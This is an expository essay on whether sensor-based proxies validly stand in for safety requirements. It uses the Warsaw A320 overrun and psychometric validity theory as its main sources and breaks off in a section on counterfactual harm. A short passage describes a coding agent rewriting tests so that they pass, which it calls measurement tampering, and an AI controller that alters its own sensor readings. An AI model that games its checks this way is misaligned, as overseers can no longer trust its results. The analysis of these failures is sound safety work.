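# Construct Validity for AI Safety Requirements That Can Only Be Checked Through Sensors

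## How a safety requirement becomes a condition on sensor readings

A safety requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world, such as that nobody working beside a robot arm gets hurt, or that an aeroplane stops before the runway ends. A machine can only act on readings from sources such as cameras, force gauges, switches or log files, so its designers have to write a second condition, in terms of those readings, to stand in for the first. AI systems have this problem in common with older control systems, and much of what engineers know about it comes from lifts, cars and aircraft.

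The *intended property* is the condition people want to hold. A *sensor* is any channel through which a system learns about the world, and a *proxy* is the quantity the system computes from its sensor readings to stand in for the intended property. Whether the proxy is a valid stand-in is a question about measurement. Psychologists have long debated a similar question, called construct validity, about whether a test score measures the unobserved attribute that people take it to measure.

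### Requirement, specification and environment

In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) distinguishes the *machine*, the computer and program that developers build, from the *environment*, the part of the world where the machine's effects appear and matter. A lift controller's environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. A *requirement* is a condition on the environment. For example, the building's owner requires the lift to come when someone presses a button, but doesn't require particular bits in the controller's memory.

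Machine and environment meet only in what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. Switching on the motor is an event in the program and also an event in the motor. The state of the sensor at floor 2 is shared as well, though in this case control lies with the environment, since only the car's movement changes it. The position of the car is not shared. The controller has to stop the car level with a floor without access to where the car is, and it can do so because the lift has some dependable properties. Jackson gives four:

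- With the polarity set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor coming on.
- The shaft lets the car move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The program is then short. It sets the polarity, switches the motor on, waits for the sensor to come on, and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts for 8 inches, stopping 0.25 inches low. Suppose wear in the brake lets the car coast for 10 inches. The program runs exactly as before, but the car now stops 1.75 inches too high, which is enough to trip a passenger.

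The third property also lets us infer the sensor's state from the car's position, but the controller has to infer the car's position from the sensor's state. If a short circuit turned the sensor on early, the property would still hold as written, and the car would be stranded between floors. Jackson presents the list as partial, so the omission isn't a mistake, but a full list would also need the converse property.

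Jackson uses R for the requirement and E for the description of the environment, which has to be true whatever the machine does. This text calls the claims that make up E *environment assumptions*. The third letter, S, is the *specification*: a requirement that mentions only shared phenomena, so that a programmer can meet it without knowing anything about lifts. The three stand in the relation

E, S ⊢ R

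which means that if the environment has the properties in E, and the machine behaves as in S, then R follows. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not the implication "E and S together imply R". An implication would be one more claim about lifts, and someone would have to go and find out whether it was true. An entailment holds by deduction alone. Every fact about the world on which the argument depends must therefore appear in E, where people can inspect it.

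A machine usually cannot meet a requirement as first stated. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) sets three conditions for turning a requirement into a specification. Everything the requirement mentions must be shared with the machine, the machine must directly control whatever it has to constrain, and the conditions for acting must depend only on the past. The paper's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The turnstile sends a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor enters. The requirement concerns entries, so it fails the first condition. If we assume that pushes and entries strictly alternate, the machine can count pushes as a proxy for entries. The proxy is no longer valid if someone climbs over the barrier.

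Sometimes nothing links a requirement to the sensor readings. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is precise, but no program can meet it with ordinary lift equipment, because the sensors cannot distinguish one passenger from another. Meeting it requires a change to the environment, for instance adding equipment that identifies passengers.

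A third example shows an assumption that looks safe but is false. Van Lamsweerde's survey of Jackson's work, *From Worlds to Machines*, describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The designers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and that a sensor registers the rise. So the software releases the brake when the engine-speed signal goes up. But starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake releases even though the driver hasn't touched the pedal. The derivation is logically valid, but it relies on the false premise that the engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator.

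Van Lamsweerde also sorts the premises by type, which affects what evidence each needs. Some are laws of nature, and some are hypotheses about conditions of use, such as that nobody uses the handbrake below minus 50 degrees. Others are expectations about people, such as that drivers press the accelerator when they want to start, and these may need training or written procedures to make them true.

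### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw in a storm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died. The accident has become a standard teaching case for requirements engineers. It is usually taught in a simplified form, so the official account is worth examining.

An A320 slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which redirect engine thrust forwards) and ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift and so press the aeroplane onto its wheels). The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions under which each device worked. The reversers deployed only if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg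 on each. The spoilers needed either that compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears. The wheel brakes worked only after the wheels had spun up to 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The flight recorder gives the sequence. Distances run from the start of a 2,800-metre runway.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
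| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew sets reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

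The aeroplane rolled along the runway for nine seconds and 755 metres with its spoilers and reversers locked. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that.

The main reason was that too little weight rested on the wheels. The aeroplane came in fast, so its wings kept producing lift after the wheels touched. The engineer Clive Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 152 knots, about the airspeed at first contact, the wings still carried 51.5 of the aeroplane's roughly 59 tonnes. That left some 7 tonnes on the wheels, while the two struts needed 12.6 tonnes between them. The crew had also banked to the right against an expected crosswind, so the load fell on one side. Leyman calculates that even a perfectly level touchdown would have meant a delay of about four seconds.

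In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the braking devices be available whenever the aeroplane is on the runway and stay locked whenever it is flying. The specification replaced "on the runway" with "both struts compressed". This assumed that an aeroplane on the runway puts at least 6,300 kg on each main strut, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. The switches correctly registered that the load was below the threshold.

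The alternative condition for the spoilers rested on a different assumption, that the wheels of a landed aeroplane spin up to match its speed over the ground. This can fail on standing water, where tyres can ride up on the water and slide without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. The Main Commission thought that aquaplaning probably affected the whole rollout, and Leyman gives it even more weight. Van Lamsweerde's version of the accident uses only this part. He suggests the false premise may have been that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That is fine as a classroom example, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the rule for the reversers did not use wheel speed.

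The design was also circular. Spoilers put the aeroplane's weight on its wheels, but the main condition for releasing them was that the wheels were already bearing weight. In an ordinary landing, the wheels bear enough weight to meet this condition almost at once. With too much lift and one wing high, the aeroplane had to wait for drag to slow it before enough weight settled on the wheels.

The left gear's tyre may have been brushing the runway before the 1,525-metre point. The Main Commission refers to the *recorded* touchdown, and explains its timing by when the strut carried enough load to close the switch. The investigators therefore relied on a strut reading in place of contact, the same substitution that had delayed the brakes.

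People writing about such systems easily confuse a physical state with the sensor reading of it. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin found that the pilots' operating manual described the ground spoilers as extending at main gear "touch down", a physical event, when the aircraft's logic had only a signal. He proposes a separate variable for the sensed version of each such event, such as "sensed-touch-down" for "touch-down". Jackson makes a similar point about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut while it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had written an explicit definition of "valve shut".

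### Why the rule was strict

A looser rule would have released the spoilers and reversers sooner, but it would also have made it easier for them to deploy in flight, which can destroy an aeroplane. The FAA case study *Boeing 767-300ER* describes how the left thrust reverser of a Lauda Air flight deployed during the climb out of Bangkok on 26 May 1991, two years before Warsaw. The aeroplane went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people aboard. On the 767, switches that distinguish ground from air normally close a valve in flight, so that no hydraulic pressure reaches the reverser. American accident investigators at the NTSB described the purpose of the 767's logic switches as preventing deployment in flight, whether caused by a failed component or by the crew.

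The Lauda accident shows the danger of the opposite error, though it did not shape the A320's rule, since the Warsaw aeroplane dated from 1990. A false "on the ground" at altitude can destroy an aeroplane within seconds, whereas a false "in the air" on the runway uses up stopping distance that most landings have to spare. A designer who weighs these two errors will require strong evidence that the aeroplane is on the ground before releasing anything. The A320's crew could not override the lock, and the Main Commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override. That would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have reopened a route to deployment in flight.

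Engineers also made a false environment assumption about the 767. Before 1991 they believed that a crew could control an aeroplane after a reverser deployed in flight. According to the FAA, airlines had reported more than 100 such events on various models without serious trouble. The manufacturer had also tested a deployment on the 767, at 220 knots and 12,000 feet with the engine at idle. But the 767's engines were closer to the front of the wing than those of earlier types, and at high speed and high power the reversed air flowed over the wing's upper surface and disrupted its lift. The evidence was sound for older aeroplanes and for slow flight, but it did not apply to a 767 in a fast climb.

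### What else caused the overrun

The Main Commission attributed the A320 crash to "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" after the warning of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach. It treated the aircraft's design and gaps in its operating manual as secondary factors that affected what the crew could do, so it would be wrong to conclude that the braking logic caused the crash.

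The crew had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed for windshear. At a height of 50 feet they were nearly 30 knots above the reference speed for the aircraft's weight. A cold front was crossing the airfield. The tower's wind report was out of date, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit display showed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it. They could still have abandoned the landing. Three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, and water covered the runway.

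Höhl and Ladkin (1997) applied a counterfactual test to the official findings, counting something as a causal factor if the accident would not have happened without it. The braking logic meets this test, as do many other factors. Two of these, the embankment beyond the runway and the runway's surface, appear in the body of the official report but not in its statement of causes.

In Leyman's model, the aeroplane needed about 3,160 metres to stop under the actual conditions. Removing only the delay in braking reduces that to 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, and removing only the excess airspeed reduces it to 2,700. The aerodynamic inputs are his own estimates, so the margins deserve little trust, but the comparison supports his view that singling out one cause is pointless. He also reports, from informal contacts, that Airbus later changed the logic to shed part of the lift as soon as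 the aeroplane touches down. That change puts weight on the struts sooner, so the old assumption is true more often.

### The chain from property to decision

These cases share a structure, and splitting it into links helps to locate a failure. The intended property depends on some physical state, which affects a sensor reading. The system computes a proxy from one or more readings, and a decision follows from the proxy. The same structure applies to a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Its sensors are logs, the outputs of the tools it calls, and test results.

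| Link | A320 | Automatic handbrake | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended property | Aeroplane stops safely on the runway | Brake is off only when the driver wants to start | Customers can still pay after a code change |
| Physical state | Wheels are on the runway | Driver is pressing the accelerator | New code handles real payments correctly |
| Sensor reading | Strut switches, wheel speeds | Engine-speed signal | Test results, error logs |
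| Proxy | Both struts compressed (for spoilers, or both wheels above 72 knots) | Engine speed is up | All tests pass |
| Decision | Unlock spoilers and reversers | Release the brake | Deploy the change |

At Warsaw, the link between the physical state and the sensor reading failed. Other links can fail even when that one holds. An aeroplane may be firmly on the runway, with every sensor registering it, and stopping may still be wrong because too little runway remains and the crew should take off again. For the coding agent, the tests may run correctly but cover only card payments, so a fault in bank transfers reaches customers even though every test passes.

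Jackson's framework allows a test result to count as a sensor reading, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of "sensor". He points out that for the developers of an operating system's core, the environment is the rest of the same computer and the programs running on it. A software agent differs from a lift controller in what it can control. Only the movement of the lift car changes the floor sensor, and Jackson and Zave hold that either the machine or the environment controls each kind of event. But an agent with permission to edit the test files can produce a passing result by repairing the code or by rewriting the test. Rewriting the test is a form of measurement tampering, in which a system makes its measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they are meant to show.

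### Two different checks

*Verification* checks whether a machine meets its specification, and one form of *validation* checks whether that specification secures what people wanted in real conditions. A system can pass the first check but fail the second. Jackson distinguishes accidents caused by programming errors, such as those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from accidents in which the software satisfies its specification but disaster still follows. The Warsaw accident is of the second kind. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and its findings describe braking logic that worked as its designers had specified, so more testing of the program against the specification would not have revealed a fault.

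Verification can be very strong, up to mathematical proof, because the phenomena at the machine's boundary, such as key presses, are designed to be unambiguous. Outside the machine, people may disagree about whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident, and any general statement about the world can have exceptions that nobody has listed. Jackson concludes that a claim to satisfy a requirement can be no more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the reality they describe. He adds that the environment assumptions have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and people change their habits around new machines in ways that are hard to predict.

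The case for a sensor-based safety requirement rests on E, which needs ordinary empirical evidence. An engineer can easily check E for the lift by standing in the shaft with a ruler, watching the sensor, and measuring whether the car coasts for eight inches. The struts of an A320 are harder to check, but someone could still have compared strut loads with wheel contact over a range of landing speeds. Both checks depend on a second, better way of observing the state in question. When the intended property is that nobody comes to harm, it is much less clear what that better way would be. Psychologists had the same problem when they tried to say what an intelligence test measures.

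## What construct validity means and how theorists disagree about it

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what people should investigate about a psychological test before publishing it. For a test that predicts success in a job, it was fairly clear that they should check whether people who score well go on to do well. Projective tests, in which a psychologist infers someone's personality from what that person sees in an inkblot or a similarly vague picture, were harder to check because there is no independent record of the personality to compare with the result. The committee introduced the term *construct validity* for cases like this, and two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, then wrote the article that made the idea famous.

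### Four kinds of validation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, sort validation studies by what the investigator compares the test with. *Predictive* validation compares it with a later outcome. For example, an employer interested only in job performance might ask applicants to manipulate blocks, then check whether their scores predict how well they do the job. *Concurrent* validation uses an outcome from about the same time, as when someone checks a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation. Psychologists call the outcome a *criterion* in both cases. *Content* validation needs no outcome. The tester defines the whole range of tasks that matter, such as the topics of a geometry course, and draws the questions systematically from it.

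An engineer who checks a lift's floor sensor against a ruler is doing concurrent validation, which works because everyone accepts the ruler as a criterion. Investigators use construct validation when they accept no criterion, and no range of tasks, as fully adequate. They claim that the score measures a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as an attribute that we postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance.

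A criterion can fall short even when it looks objective. A researcher could define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate, but an animal that spent those hours running needs more food than one that slept. Expert judgement can fall short too. Suppose a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots when copying a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity, so Cronbach and Meehl conclude that it would be arbitrary to call the rating the criterion and the dots the test.

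We could check the psychiatrist against something better, but that would need checking too. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, connects this regress to an old philosophical puzzle about sorting apples. If we sort good apples from bad by colour, we can find out whether colour works only if we already have another way to tell which apples are good.

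### A network in place of a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl replace the missing criterion with a pattern of evidence. Their example, with invented figures, is a test called X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations come up. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Further studies then find the following:

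- X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is.
- X correlates .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency that painful electric shocks cause.
- X correlates .68 with an existing questionnaire, the Taylor Anxiety scale.
- The average score is highest in patients with an anxiety state, and falls through patients with reactive depression and people without a diagnosis to those with a psychopathic personality.
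- Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates .60 with the response to a threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction isn't peculiar to one subject.
- X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values.

Most of these results are what we would expect if X measured anxiety. The near-zero correlations matter as much, because a measure of ambition should correlate with students' vocational aims, and X does not.

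The expectations come from a *nomological network*, the set of lawlike relations that involve a construct. Some relations connect two observable things, such as sweating over one exam and sweating over another. Others connect a construct with something observable, such as anxiety with sweating, or with another construct, such as anxiety with depression. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or no result could count against the network. On this account, the network also gives the construct its meaning. Physicists use different procedures to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but they call both temperature because one theory covers both.

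When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. Users of a test also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one that a test is valid will convince the other that it isn't. A team that wants a proxy for "harm" has to settle the same kind of disagreement before it gathers any data.

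Correlations are only part of the evidence. An investigator can also watch people take the test, and may notice that they fail a mathematics question because they misread it. Or she can intervene, for example by coaching pupils. Following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, Cronbach and Meehl say that if coaching also improves pupils' thinking at school, the higher score reflects a real improvement, but a test whose scores rise while schoolwork stays the same is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

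A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People first had an idea of temperature because some objects feel hotter than others. The expansion of mercury roughly matched what people felt, even though a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness. Observers also agreed on its readings. These readings revealed regularities that touch had missed: samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury. Finally, the kinetic theory explained in terms of unobservable particles why mercury expands when it gets hotter. By then nobody would have rejected a thermometer because it disagreed with how warm a room felt. Cronbach and Meehl call this a legitimate way of lifting ourselves by our bootstraps.

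Cronbach and Meehl compare the thermometer to intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements. If a child now has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' view. But the case for trusting the thermometer is stronger, because it rests on physical regularities and a theory of heat, and psychology has little to match them. Hathcoat reports relative consensus that nobody has found networks of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described in education or the social sciences. Many sensors are in a better position than psychological tests, since physics explains how a strain gauge or a camera works. However, that physics only explains how the sensor measures force or light, and the safety requirement usually concerns something that has to be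 inferred from those measurements.

### Reliability

A reading can be very consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Classical test theory, the standard starting point for the statistics of testing, writes an observed score as

X = T + E

where T is the "true score" and E is random error. As Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out in a short primer, reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

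ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

If true scores have a variance of 8 and errors a variance of 2, reliability is 8/10, or .8.

The name "true score" is misleading. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, point out that T is by definition the score we would expect from that same test, so every test measures its own true score perfectly. Nothing in the equation refers to intelligence, anxiety or safety. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, treats reliability as necessary for validity, since pure noise measures nothing, but not as sufficient. His example is hair length, which we can measure very reliably but which is useless as a measure of intelligence.

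Adding measurements improves reliability. If k parallel items each have reliability ρ, their total has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so four items with a reliability of .5 each give a total with a reliability of .8. An engineer can do the same with duplicate sensors, provided their errors are independent. But four engine-speed sensors would not have fixed the automatic handbrake, because all four would have correctly registered the same misleading rise.

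### Whether validity belongs to a test or to its use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Later theorists built on that remark. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, cites the American professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, asking whether a test is valid makes sense only if we specify what it is evidence of and for what purpose.

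The psychologist Samuel Messick did the most to bring the older kinds of validity together under one heading. He counted everything that bears on the meaning of a score as evidence about construct validity, which he divided into six aspects. The *content* aspect concerns whether the tasks cover the construct, and the *substantive* aspect concerns the mental processes people actually use to answer. The *structural* aspect concerns whether the scoring fits the way the construct is organised. *Generalisability* concerns whether scores carry over to other tasks, groups and occasions, and the *external* aspect concerns how they relate to other measures. The *consequential* aspect concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the scores.

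Messick also named two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test misses part of the construct, and *construct-irrelevant variance* means scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. The example of the coding agent whose tests covered only card payments shows the first problem, and the handbrake example shows the second.

Critics of this account objected that if all evidence about the meaning of a score is relevant, a test developer cannot know where to start or when to stop. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist at the Educational Testing Service, answered by treating validation as an argument. The developer first writes down every inference from the performance to the decision, then looks for evidence on each. Peh and colleagues list the usual steps: from a performance to a score, from that score to how the person would do on similar tasks, from there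 to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. At Warsaw, for instance, the faulty inference was from "light load" to "still flying".

The best reason to tie validity to use is that the same score can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. Hathcoat describes twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. An instructor who uses them as a sign of what students learned in one course might need only to compare them with the course objectives. Using them to measure statistical aptitude, or to place students in academic programmes, would take much stronger evidence. The strut switches are a higher-stakes example, and a single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would hide the difference between the claims they support. Two closed switches are good evidence that the aeroplane is on the ground, so they are a sensible safeguard against a reverser deploying in flight, but an open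 switch is much poorer evidence that the aeroplane is in the air.

Kane also considers consequences when evaluating how a score is used. Bad consequences can make a use unacceptable without undermining the interpretation of the score, so good evidence for the interpretation isn't enough to justify the use. A camera system might correctly recognise when a worker is tired, but an employer might still be wrong to dismiss people based on its output.

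The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues think that this whole line of work went wrong. For Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if two things are true:

- the attribute exists;
- variations in the attribute cause variation in the outcomes of the measurement.

On this view, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on what anybody knows. A test can be valid before anyone has studied it, or invalid despite impressive supporting evidence. *Validation* is the activity of finding out whether a test is valid. Validity is also yes-or-no on this view, whereas Cronbach and Meehl, Messick and Kane all treat it as a matter of degree.

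Borsboom and colleagues object partly to the rival view's wording. If "IQ scores measure intelligence" is an interpretation, then calling it valid can only mean that it is true, and they see no gain in having a second word for that. Their more serious objection is that measurement requires more than correlation. Almost everything correlates a little with almost everything else, so if correlation were enough, every test would measure every attribute to some extent.

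The valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which tracked the current controlling the valve, shows why Borsboom's causal condition matters. As long as the valve responded to the current, a correlational study would have found a nearly perfect match between valve and indicator. But the valve's position had no effect on the indicator, so someone applying the condition could have used the wiring diagram alone to reject the indicator as a measure of valve position.

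A good objection to Borsboom's definition is that it states what must be true for a test to be valid but gives little help in finding out whether it is true. Hathcoat notes that Borsboom gives few details on how to establish this, and that even a statistical model that fits the data well doesn't show causation, because other models may fit equally well. The most developed suggestion is to start with a theory of how the attribute produces answers and build the test from it. Psychologists have done this with a task in which children predict which way a balance scale will tip. They know which strategies children use at different stages, so they can construct problems that a child using a given strategy will tend to get wrong.

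The causal condition can also be too easy to satisfy. Pressing a car's accelerator exists as a physical state, and variations in it cause variations in engine speed. The engine-speed signal therefore meets both conditions for a valid measure of pressing the accelerator, even though the air conditioning raises it too. Borsboom and colleagues have a partial answer. In one of the measurement theories they examine, a score measures an attribute only if the score doesn't systematically depend on anything else when the attribute is held fixed. The signal fails that test because it also depends on the air conditioning. But they concede that we aren't forced by logic or evidence to choose that theory over its competitors, so the meaning of validity remains to some extent open.

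The two camps would ask different questions about a force gauge in the wrist of a robot arm that is there to detect when the arm is pressing on a person. A follower of Kane would start with the decision the readings are used for, because letting people work closer after low readings needs different and more demanding evidence than stopping the arm after a high one. A follower of Borsboom would press on the arm with known forces in different places and trace how contact produces a reading. If a push at the elbow never reaches the wrist, the gauge doesn't measure contact at the elbow, even if its readings correlated with contact in trials where people happened to touch only the hand.

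Engineers can combine these views. Hathcoat notes that somebody who follows Kane can adopt "variation in the attribute causes variation in the score" as one of the interpretations to defend. That seems right for a safety proxy. The causal claim should be a separate part of the argument, because a correlation without it may disappear in exactly the kind of fault the sensor is there to catch. It can't be the whole argument, because the strut switches did respond to contact with the ground and the aeroplane still ran off the runway.

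### How much of a score is valid

If validity comes in degrees, researchers should estimate its size. Cronbach and Meehl called for this in 1955 and showed how to set rough bounds. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent is related to it. The share related to creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent.

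Schimmack complains that psychologists constantly cite the article but almost never do this. A typical paper states that its measures "have demonstrated construct validity" and treats the question as settled, often with only a reliability figure as support. Where researchers have compared several methods, the limited evidence suggests that about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid. He suspects that people don't look for such numbers partly because they are embarrassing.

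Another reason is the effort required, since an estimate takes at least three independent methods. If two methods have nothing in common except the construct, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with the construct. A correlation of .4 could then come from two mediocre methods at about .63 each, or from a good one at .8 and a poor one at .5. Adding a third method gives three correlations, which are enough to work out how strongly each method correlates with the construct. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists use to compare measurements of several attributes by several methods, rests on the same idea. Kane has objected that most areas of research lack the theory to support such models. Schimmack accepts this for educational testing, but thinks that researchers who study attitudes, personality and wellbeing know enough to begin.

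His demand also applies to sensors, but a share of variance is an average over all the cases in the data, and most cases are ordinary. The A320's switches would have scored very well across a sample of normal landings. A proxy can track the intended property closely in ordinary cases but fail in a rare one where somebody is in danger, and that failure would hardly change the coefficient.

### From tests to sensors

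To apply these ideas to a safety requirement, we have to decide what each one corresponds to. The example in the right-hand column is a robot arm that shares a workspace with people.

| In testing | In sensing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | Situation | Ten seconds in which a worker reaches past the arm |
| Item | Sensor channel | Wrist force gauge, overhead camera |
| Score | Proxy | A risk score computed from peak force and distance |
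| Construct | Intended property | The worker is unhurt |
| Criterion | Independently obtained outcome | A medical record of injuries |
| No counterpart | Acting AI system | The controller that chooses how the arm moves |

The bottom row matters most. In ordinary testing, the statistical models describe how a candidate's ability produces their answers, and they include no one else who can change either. The robot's controller can change both the worker's safety and the sensor readings, because its movements affect whether the worker gets hurt, how hard the wrist presses and what the camera can see. It may also use the proxy to choose its next movement, in which case the score affects the thing it is supposed to measure.

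People do try to influence their scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which answers change when the investigator tells people to make themselves look good to an employer. In those studies the person who distorts the score is also the person with the attribute, whereas in the safety case the attribute belongs to a situation that a separate agent acts on. The closest human parallel would be a tutor whose pay depends on pupils' marks and who has a key to the room where the answer sheets are kept. The tutor could raise marks by teaching well, by drilling pupils in exam technique or by altering the sheets. Gulliksen's distinction covers the first two. Examiners treat the third as a breach of security and leave it out of the measurement model.

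Peh and colleagues come nearer to modelling an outsider. They study work tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant, so that a candidate with no skill can paste in the task and send back the reply. In their model the probability of success is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

where θ is the candidate's ability, F(θ) is the probability of succeeding through that ability, and c is the rate at which the assistant's answer passes without it. Someone with no skill at all still succeeds at the rate c. This works because c is a fixed number for a given assistant and task, which the tester can estimate in advance and has to estimate again whenever the assistant changes. A controller that is still learning offers no such fixed number. The assistant also doesn't choose its answers by watching the candidate's score.

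### One system over time

Most models in psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement, describe how people differ from each other at one point in time, but a safety monitor has to follow a single system over time. This is another mismatch between testing and sensing, and it would remain even if the AI system didn't disturb the readings.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that conclusions about differences between people don't support conclusions about causes within one person. (A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes underlies the observed scores.) For example, data from comparing different people support the claim that a less intelligent person, tested in Einstein's place, would have scored lower on an IQ test. They don't support the causal claim that Einstein himself would have scored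 lower if he had been less intelligent.

Differences in height, by contrast, have the same effect within a person as between people. If we give Einstein platform shoes, he can reach the upper shelves just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that the same is true of intelligence. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he can't keep a series of patterns in mind and the other because he can't rotate shapes. Peter Molenaar and colleagues ran simulations in which each individual had a different underlying structure. A simple model with one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between individuals extremely well, although most of the individuals didn't have that structure.

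Borsboom and colleagues call a construct *locally homogeneous* when the same structure describes differences between people and changes within each person. They expect this to be rare in psychology, with moods and arousal among the likelier candidates. It is more common in physical measurement, where, for example, the same process produces every thermometer reading. A force gauge probably measures a locally homogeneous construct, but a risk score fitted to the records of a whole fleet may not.

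A company with two hundred warehouse robots might count each robot's emergency stops. Robots in crowded buildings stop more often and injure more people, so the count is a decent measure of danger across the fleet. But if dust covered the camera that one robot uses to detect people, that robot would become more dangerous while its stops might fall by half over a month. A company using the count to monitor that robot would wrongly conclude from the fleet's statistics that it had become safer.

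Reliability changes as well when we move from many systems to one. In the earlier calculation, a true-score variance of 8 and an error variance of 2 gave a reliability of .8. Suppose that true-score variance came from differences between robots, and that the true risk of a single robot has a variance of only 0.5 over a quiet month. With the same sensor and error variance, reliability falls to 0.5/2.5, or .2, and most of the variation in the monitor's readings is noise. Evidence for a monitor therefore has to come from repeated readings of the system it will monitor, over a period in which the danger rises and falls. If the danger doesn't vary by itself, someone has to vary it on purpose, for instance by sending a dummy into the robot's path.

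## Whether harm is something a sensor can measure

Sending a dummy into a robot's path tests whether a monitor responds to danger, but testing whether it responds to harm requires first deciding what harm is. This is difficult because, on the most widely accepted definition, harm depends on more than what happened to a person.

### Worse off than one would have been

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this account into a quantity that a computer can calculate.

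In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, so a hospital that compared death rates would see no difference. Doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

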